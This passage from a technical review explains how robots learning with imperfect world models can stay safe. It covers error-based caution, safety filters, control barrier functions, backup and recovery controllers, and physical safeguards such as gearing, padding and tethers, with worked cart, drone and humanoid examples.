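Berger and colleagues found errors of this harder kind in a widely used type of world model. They trained it on four simulated tasks and used the disagreement among five networks as the error estimate. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, it tended to drift back towards familiar ones, and the networks' predictions converged again even as the predicted motion diverged from the true motion. A model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds instead became visibly unstable, and its uncertainty rose. Berger and colleagues call the evidence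 for the drift qualitative. If the drift is common, however, a long prediction can look most trustworthy after it has diverged from the true motion. It can also overestimate how well the robot will do, because a trained robot's familiar states are often those in which it is doing well.

### Using the observed error

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) bases the robot's caution on the model error that the robot observes. The method starts with a learned safety score $V$ for each latent state. A negative score means that the robot will fail even if it does its best to avoid failure. Before each command, the software predicts the next latent state $\hat z$, and a backup controller takes over if $V(\hat z)$ is too low. But $V$ is trained inside the world model, so if the model predicts harmless outcomes for dangerous commands, the safety scores will be too high as well.

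At each step, the software compares the predicted latent state with the one it computes from the new camera image, and records the distance $e_t$ between them. From recent distances it calculates a radius $q$ and replaces the safety score with the worst one nearby:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z - \hat z\| \le \min(q,\,q_{\max})} V(z) .$$

If recent predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the score hardly changes. If they have been poor, the radius is larger, so the search covers more states and the backup controller takes over earlier. The cap $q_{\max}$, which comes from earlier calibration runs, keeps the search from reaching meaningless latent states. Each run starts with the radius at this cap because there are no recent errors yet.

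The radius follows a rule called *adaptive conformal inference*. It is a quantile of the recorded errors, chosen so that a fraction $\alpha_t$ of them lie above it. After each step the rule updates that fraction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.05\,(0.2 - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and widens the radius. Each hit raises it by 0.01, so the rule settles where one step in five is a miss. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero and the radius to its cap.

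### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

In a first test, a simulated car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. The three existing methods that Cao and Bansal used for comparison let it hit an obstacle. One relied on disagreement within an ensemble, which was as low inside the slippery area as outside because the networks had all learned the same dry-floor dynamics and made the same errors. Another checked whether the safety scores were consistent with one another, and they were, because they all came from the same wrong model. The observed error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area, and the new method steered it away in time.

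A simulated robot arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the model had only its ordinary errors, the new method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. When the researchers altered the timing of the model's steps or delayed its images, the new method had the highest success rate. The ensemble method had fewer failures under those changes, but often because it stalled. It classed so many states as unfamiliar that the backup controller kept interrupting the task. The new method also left more tasks unfinished under those changes, partly because the main controller had not learned how to resume after an interruption.

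A real Franka Panda arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A tomato on the floor counted as a failure, so the researchers could measure many failures with little danger. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful motions in each of three conditions with each of four methods, for 480 runs in all. They counted how many failed motions each method turned into successes and how many successful ones still succeeded.

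In familiar conditions, all the methods rescued a significant number of failed motions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new method and the ensemble method still rescued many, while the other two mostly failed. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best existing method rescued only half as many motions as the new one. The delay is a fault in perception, not in the dynamics, and the new method cannot distinguish between the two. This hardly matters for triggering caution, but someone who wants to repair the model would need a separate test.

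Cao and Bansal also prove a loose limit on how often the observed error can exceed the radius. With the settings used on the real arm, the error may exceed the radius in up to 56 per cent of the steps in a ten-second run of 150 steps, and this limit holds with only 75 per cent probability. The proof also applies only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the backup controller intervenes. They acknowledge that the method provides no formal guarantee of safety. The evidence for it comes from experiments on two robot arm tasks and one simulated car.

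### Does the warning come early enough?

Detecting an error helps only if the robot can still avoid the danger by the time the software reacts. The calculation itself was fast enough on the real arm. It took about 40 ms per step on a high-end graphics card, more than twice as long as the other methods, but commands to the arm were 67 ms apart.

For a faster robot, the time needed to gather evidence may be the larger problem. A cart moving at 2 m/s with the same 15 measurements per second travels 13 cm between measurements, and 67 cm during the five misses that bring the radius to its cap. It then needs 0.8 m to stop. With this slowest response, the first sign of trouble must appear about 1.5 m from the wall. The radius usually starts to grow sooner, because the software calculates it from a record that includes each large error. A more sensitive rule would react faster, but it would interrupt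 the robot more often for harmless errors.

Some errors produce no early sign. While the cart rolls towards the wall at constant speed, its prediction error stays at zero, no matter how wrong its braking figure is. In the original example, the error appears only once the brakes are fully on, which is too late. The slippery area in the car experiment was easier to handle because it affected the car's ordinary motion while there was still room to turn.

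The cart could check its model by braking fully for a tenth of a second while it is still 3 m away. Its speed would drop by 0.40 m/s with the nominal brakes but only 0.25 m/s with the real ones, a difference that an ordinary speed sensor can detect. The test takes a little time and leaves more than 2 m in which to stop.

Such a test works only if the robot can try the critical manoeuvre briefly and then return to safe motion. For example, a drone has to descend to measure the ground effect, and at each stage it needs enough height and spare thrust to climb away if the force is outside the predicted range.

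## Which safeguards still hold when the model is wrong?

Suppose a drone is sinking at 2 m/s, and the maximum rotor thrust in its model is 1.5 times its weight. According to the model, full thrust would stop the descent within 0.41 m, so half a metre of height seems enough to recover. If the real rotors produce 20 per cent less thrust, the drone needs 1.02 m to stop and hits the ground.

Most safeguards, like this reserve of height, tolerate model error up to a preset limit and can fail once the error exceeds it.

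### Filters that check every command

A *safety filter* checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any command that could take the robot out of the safe set. For the cart, the filter checks whether it could still stop before the wall. At a distance $d$ from the wall and with an assumed deceleration $a$, the highest speed the filter can allow is $\sqrt{2ad}$. The table shows the result at 0.7 m.

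| Deceleration the filter assumes | Speed it allows | Impact if the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² | Impact if they deliver 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 2.37 m/s | 1.45 m/s | 1.67 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 1.87 m/s | none | 0.84 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.67 m/s | none | none |

A designer who measured a braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s² on a dry floor might treat that as the worst case. On a wet floor that allows only 2 m/s², the cart would hit the wall at 0.84 m/s even if the filter worked as designed.

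An effect missing from the filter's equations can do more harm than a wrong parameter value. Suppose the brakes do deliver 2 m/s², but only 0.15 s after the command. At the permitted 1.67 m/s, the cart rolls 0.25 m before it begins to slow and reaches the wall at 1.0 m/s. A filter that included the delay would have allowed at most 1.4 m/s.

A *control barrier function* makes the filter intervene gradually. For the cart, a suitable function is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop,

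$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

and the filter requires $h$ to shrink no faster than $\alpha h$ per second, where the designer chooses $\alpha$. If $u$ is the commanded deceleration, $h$ changes at a rate of $-v + vu/a$ on the filter's model, so the condition becomes

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

Far from the wall, the right-hand side is negative and the filter does not restrict the controller. At $h = 0$, the filter requires full braking.

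With $a$ = 2.5 m/s² and $\alpha$ = 1 per second, a cart approaching at 2 m/s has to start braking 2.8 m from the wall, and the filter never commands more than about 1.1 m/s² of braking. Brakes limited to 2 m/s² are then more than enough, but this margin depends on braking early. If a person steps out 0.7 m in front of a cart moving at 1.87 m/s, $h$ immediately drops to zero. The cart brakes fully, but with the weaker brakes $h$ still falls below zero.

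*Reachability analysis* can find the boundary for machines that have no such simple formula. It works backwards from the unsafe states and marks every state from which disturbances within a set limit could force the robot into one, whatever the robot does. The filter takes over at the edge of the marked region. It keeps the robot out of the unsafe states if the limit is large enough to cover both model error and outside disturbances. The calculation becomes much harder with each added state variable, so engineers would have to simplify a humanoid's model first, which adds more error.

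*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2025) points out that a safety filter is easy to add to any learning method but can make exploration arbitrarily bad. The commands it replaces are often the ones that would have revealed the most about the robot's dynamics.

### Plans that lead home under every remaining model

Prajapat and colleagues instead make safety a condition on the whole plan. Their method needs a *home region* $R$, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the robot indefinitely, such as a hover over open ground. Let $S$ be the safe set and $\mathcal F_n$ the set of dynamics models that still agree with the data after $n$ updates. The robot may carry out a plan of $H$ steps only if

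$$x_h \in S \ \text{ for } h = 0,\dots,H-1 \quad\text{and}\quad x_H \in R, \qquad\text{for every } f \in \mathcal F_n,$$

and for every disturbance within a stated limit.

Every plan ends at home, but the robot rarely has to go back there. It follows the plan until it has recorded something informative. The software then updates the set of models and looks for a new informative plan that starts from the current state and ends at home. If it finds none, the robot follows the rest of the old plan, which is still valid because new data can only remove models from the set.

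To explore, the software picks one model from the set and plans a route that, under this model, passes through a state with uncertain dynamics. The chosen model is probably wrong, so the robot may never reach that state. But if the robot misses it by more than a calculable distance, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, so the recorded data is still informative.

The paper proves that, with a probability the user can choose, the robot stays in the safe set throughout and needs only a finite number of updates. This guarantee requires the true dynamics to be in $\mathcal F_n$, which depends on the norm bound that users find hard to supply. The robot must also be able to move between any two states of the home region under every model in $\mathcal F_n$. Because $\mathcal F_n$ contains infinitely many models, the software samples a finite number of them to approximate the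 states the robot could reach.

Prajapat and colleagues simulated a drone with aerodynamic disturbances and a racing car, running each ten times. Their method accumulated about a tenth of the tracking error of a learner that explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before starting its task. They report no loss of safety. However, the published comparison mainly covers how well the vehicles tracked their paths and provides little evidence about what would happen if the true dynamics were outside the set.

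As and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters that a planner considers every plausible model. Their method allows a controller only if its expected total violation of the safety constraint stays within a limit under the worst of those models. Among the allowed controllers, it runs the one that should visit the most uncertain states. On a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the method had no violations in ten learning runs. A version that planned with only the average prediction violated the constraints, as did an exploration method that planned without them. The cautious method earned a lower final reward than either.

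The result is good evidence for guarding against the whole set of models, at least on two small systems with Gaussian processes. A second version of the method learns from camera images with an ensemble of neural networks. It needs a warm-up of 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a network with random weights cannot predict what is safe. After the warm-up, it violated the constraints far less than earlier methods. But a robot running at 20 steps per second would need another safeguard during the warm-up, which would last almost three hours.

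Measurements can at least show when a whole set of models is wrong. Suppose the models assume that the cart decelerates at between 2 and 4 m/s², but it decelerates at 1.5 m/s² in its first stop. No model in the set fits this measurement, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the software should stop exploring rather than use the nearest value in the range. This check helps only if the cart still has enough room to stop safely when it detects the mismatch.

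### Handing over to a cautious controller

Planning for every model at every step takes a lot of computation. A robot that already has a slow but safe controller can instead keep it as a backup and use a learning controller the rest of the time, but it needs a rule for when to switch between them.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give each run a cost budget $D$. Let $C_t$ be the cost the robot has incurred so far. Before each command $u_t$, the software estimates the cost $Q(x_t, u_t)$ of carrying out that command and then following the backup controller for the rest of the run. The learning controller may continue as long as

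$$C_t + Q(x_t, u_t) < D ,$$

if one leaves out the discounting of later costs. To err on the safe side, the estimate adds a penalty $\lambda\sigma$ at every step, where $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4. A gentle turn with an estimated cost of 3 can go ahead. A sharper turn with an estimated cost of 4 and an uncertainty penalty of 3 would bring the total to 11, so the backup controller takes over.

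The learning controller trains inside the learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the rule would trigger a handover. The learning controller then receives only the reward that the backup controller would be expected to earn from that point on. This teaches it to avoid handovers whenever it can safely earn more than the backup. In the simulated tests, handovers became rarer as training went on.

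The method, called SOOPER, is one of the few of this kind tested on hardware. A remote-controlled racing car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It received 60 commands per second, and there were delays in both its steering and throttle response and the motion-capture measurements. Its backup controller came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the backup controller and on average stayed within its budget throughout. The car also improved within its budget when the backup controller was instead trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

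The car may have touched a tyre and still stayed within the budget, because each contact uses up an amount equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment. A budget can therefore allow a soft touch while ruling out a fast crash. That makes sense for a small car and tyres, but it would be a poor rule near people unless the budget were close to zero.

The method's proof assumes that the backup controller is safe under every plausible model and that the uncertainty estimate $\sigma$ is calibrated. In practice, $\sigma$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. Such disagreement stayed low on Cao and Bansal's slippery floor, so the handover to the backup controller could come too late on a floor like that.

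Wendl and colleagues tested some kinds of model error in simulation. They trained a backup controller for the racing car on a model that ignores the forces between tyre and ground, then let the car learn on a model that includes them. They also added random disturbances of up to a quarter of the maximum command in all five simulated tasks. The method stayed within its budget each time. These results suggest that a sufficiently cautious backup can tolerate a fair amount of model error, including some unmodelled dynamics.

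A simple automatic brake can also work as a backup. On a simulated robot that had to find a small target, it kept the cost within the limit, but learning was slower than with a trained backup controller. The brake came with a different handover rule, so it may not account for the whole difference. It plausibly contributed, since a robot that has braked is safe but no closer to its target.

### Recovery controllers for robots that can fall

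Because a walking robot cannot simply brake, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) uses a *recovery controller* that takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a region around its normal standing posture, and returns it to that region. The region starts small and grows during training. The trigger depends only on the measured posture, so an error in a learned dynamics model cannot delay it.

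Recovery can still fail if the model overestimates the torque the robot can produce. For example, a model might assume that the ankles of a 47 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m up can deliver 46 N m. That would be enough for the robot to push itself upright from a stationary lean of up to 6.4° without taking a step. If the real ankles deliver only 32 N m, the limit is 4.4°, and a recovery controller that takes over at 5° is too late.

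The researchers counted falls in simulation, with ten training runs for each robot. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Ant is a simple four-legged robot, and Go1 is a model of a commercial four-legged robot made by Unitree. They compared the counts with those from PPO, a standard learning method, without a recovery controller.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO alone | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if falls while training the recovery controller count |
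|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is more relevant for a team that has no recovery controller yet. For Ant, it implies roughly 18,000 falls before the main training began. A team can spread these falls over many training runs by reusing the controller, or avoid the damage by training it in simulation. But a controller trained in simulation may meet different dynamics on the real robot. In these experiments, the controller was trained and used in the same simulated environment, so they do not test how well it copes with model error.

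The recovery controller was less reliable for the Ant than for the other two robots. In tests from states that came up in training, it rescued the Ant 70 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the others. Two other learning methods that used the same recovery controller led to about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, more than with no recovery controller. Daneshmand and colleagues explain this as a cycle in which the robot relies on being rescued, so it keeps entering dangerous states and never learns to avoid them, and the rescues often fail. Their own method breaks the cycle by imitating the recovery controller's actions, but only from successful rescues.

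On Walker2D, another simulated robot, even worse recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. The paper recommends measuring a recovery controller's success rate before training begins. For a real robot, that test should use the robot's actual dynamics, perhaps with the robot on a tether.

Simply penalising falls was a much less reliable safeguard. A penalty influences what the robot learns from a fall but does not prevent that fall. CPO, a common method of this kind, had about as few falls as SafeExplorer on Ant. On Go1, however, it had 37,364 falls, more than twice as many as PPO, and exceeded its set limit by a factor of 19.

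### When no safe test can reveal the dynamics

All of these methods assume that the robot can learn what it needs from tests it knows to be safe. Sometimes it cannot. Suppose a balancing robot carries a swinging load, and its lean $x$ depends on the load's angle $y$ through

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + c\,y_k .$$

The robot must keep its lean within 10°, and nobody knows any limit on $c$, the change in lean per degree of load swing. If the load hangs straight down, its swing $y$ is zero and a test reveals nothing about $c$. If the load is slightly off centre, some possible value of $c$ would push the lean past 10°. A gentler test does not help, because a larger $c$ would make that one unsafe too. A safe test is possible if someone can guarantee that $c$ is between −5 and 5. With the robot upright, a 1° swing then changes the lean by at most 5°, and one exact measurement gives $c$.

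Ahmadi and colleagues turn this into a general check for linear systems $x_{k+1} = A x_k$ with exact measurements. A test from state $x$ reveals $Ax$. By linearity, tests from two states also reveal the response to any combination of them, so a new test adds information only if its starting state is not a combination of earlier ones. After every test, the algorithm finds the starting states that are safe under all the matrices that remain possible. If more than one matrix remains and none of these states would add information, the robot cannot safely determine which matrix is correct.

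The proof shows that no other choice of tests would have done better. Longer test runs do not help either, because they have to stay safe for more steps. If safe learning is possible, a system with $n$ states needs at most $n$ tests. In an example with four states, the algorithm started with only the bounds −4 and 4 on each of the 16 coefficients and recovered all of them in four tests.

Finite limits such as these are enough for any linear system that can rest at zero, provided the safe set includes some room around zero. A small enough test is then safe under every matrix within those limits. On real robots, sensor noise can hide the result of a very small test, so the robot may need many repetitions or a tighter initial limit.

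In nonlinear systems, unsafe behaviour can also separate one safe behaviour from another. Suppose a legged robot is stable when it walks slowly and when it runs, but falls at every speed in between. A learner that starts from the walk and changes speed in small steps can never reach the run safely. Prajapat and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to behaviour that connects to the starting point through other safe behaviour. Reaching the rest requires either outside knowledge, such as a demonstration or a good simulation, or a test that might fail.

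### What caution costs

The performance lost to caution is easiest to see in the cart. A filter that assumes braking at 2 m/s² after a delay of 0.15 s allows 1.4 m/s at 0.7 m from the wall. If the brakes really deliver 4 m/s² without delay, the cart could have gone at 2.37 m/s, so the filter made it 41 per cent slower than necessary. The designer can recover some of this speed by testing enough stops, on the floors and with the loads that the cart will meet at work, to justify assuming a higher deceleration.

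With learned models, safeguards often slow learning or lower the final reward, as in the pendulum tests. Wendl and colleagues varied the penalty $\lambda$ on one simulated task. Higher values kept the robot within its budget more consistently but reduced performance, though not by much. The best setting depends on how serious a violation would be, which the learning software cannot determine.

Interventions can also interfere with learning. After a recovery, the log contains commands from two controllers, and a learning method may treat them all as coming from the controller being trained. Daneshmand and colleagues tested a version that did this and counted 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as with their full method, though the two versions also differed in two other ways. A dynamics model avoids part of this problem as long as the log contains the command that reached the motors. If the log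 contains the command that the filter rejected, the model will learn the wrong response.

The need for an initial safe controller is harder to avoid. A cart can use its brake, and a drone in open air can use a well-tested hover. For a humanoid with a new load, the initial controller usually comes from a simulator or earlier data. Wendl and colleagues train theirs in many versions of a simulator and penalise actions whose outcomes differ between versions. Like ordinary domain randomisation, this covers only the effects that the designer varies.

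### Limits built into the machine

Physical measures depend least on the dynamics model. If gearing keeps a 20 kg cart from driving faster than 0.5 m/s on a level floor, it carries at most 2.5 J of kinetic energy, even if its brakes fail and its model is completely wrong. At 2 m/s it would carry 40 J. A software speed limit gives the same protection only if it does not rely on a faulty speed estimate.

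A torque limit restricts how hard a robot can push, whatever its controller commands. An arm limited to 20 N m at a joint can press with no more than 40 N at 0.5 m from that joint. The limit does not remove the energy of an arm that is already moving fast, and it cannot hold up a falling humanoid. It may even cause a fall, because a humanoid with weaker ankles can't recover from as large a lean.

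Padding reduces the force of a collision that the other safeguards failed to prevent. At 0.84 m/s the 20 kg cart has 7 J of kinetic energy. If a hard bumper stops it within 5 mm, the average force is 1,400 N. If foam stops it over 5 cm, the average force is 140 N. The protective shell on Smith and colleagues' four-legged robot served the same purpose.

A tether has to carry more than the robot's weight when it stops a fall. If a 47 kg humanoid falls through 10 cm of slack and the rope stops it over another 10 cm, the average force on the rope is about 920 N, twice the robot's weight. A tether also changes the dynamics, which may be why the H1 thrashed on its crane in July 2025. A safe test rig therefore needs a frame strong enough to stop a fall and a controller that switches off when the feet lose contact.

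An emergency stop helps if stopping is safe and the stop acts in time. A drone or a standing humanoid needs a controlled landing or crouch instead. A switch in the cart's bumper reacts to contact without any prediction. Braking at 2 m/s² from 0.5 m/s, the cart travels about 6 cm after the switch trips, so the bumper must compress by at least that much.

These measures rest on physical assumptions too. Gearing may not hold back a loaded cart on a slope, and a free-rolling cart that starts from rest at the top of a 10 cm high ramp can reach 1.4 m/s. Foam hardens, and brakes wear. But engineers can test these assumptions before learning begins, for example by rolling the fully loaded cart into its bumper at 0.5 m/s. Updating the dynamics model cannot change the result of that test, but a heavier load or a worn brake can, so engineers have to repeat it.
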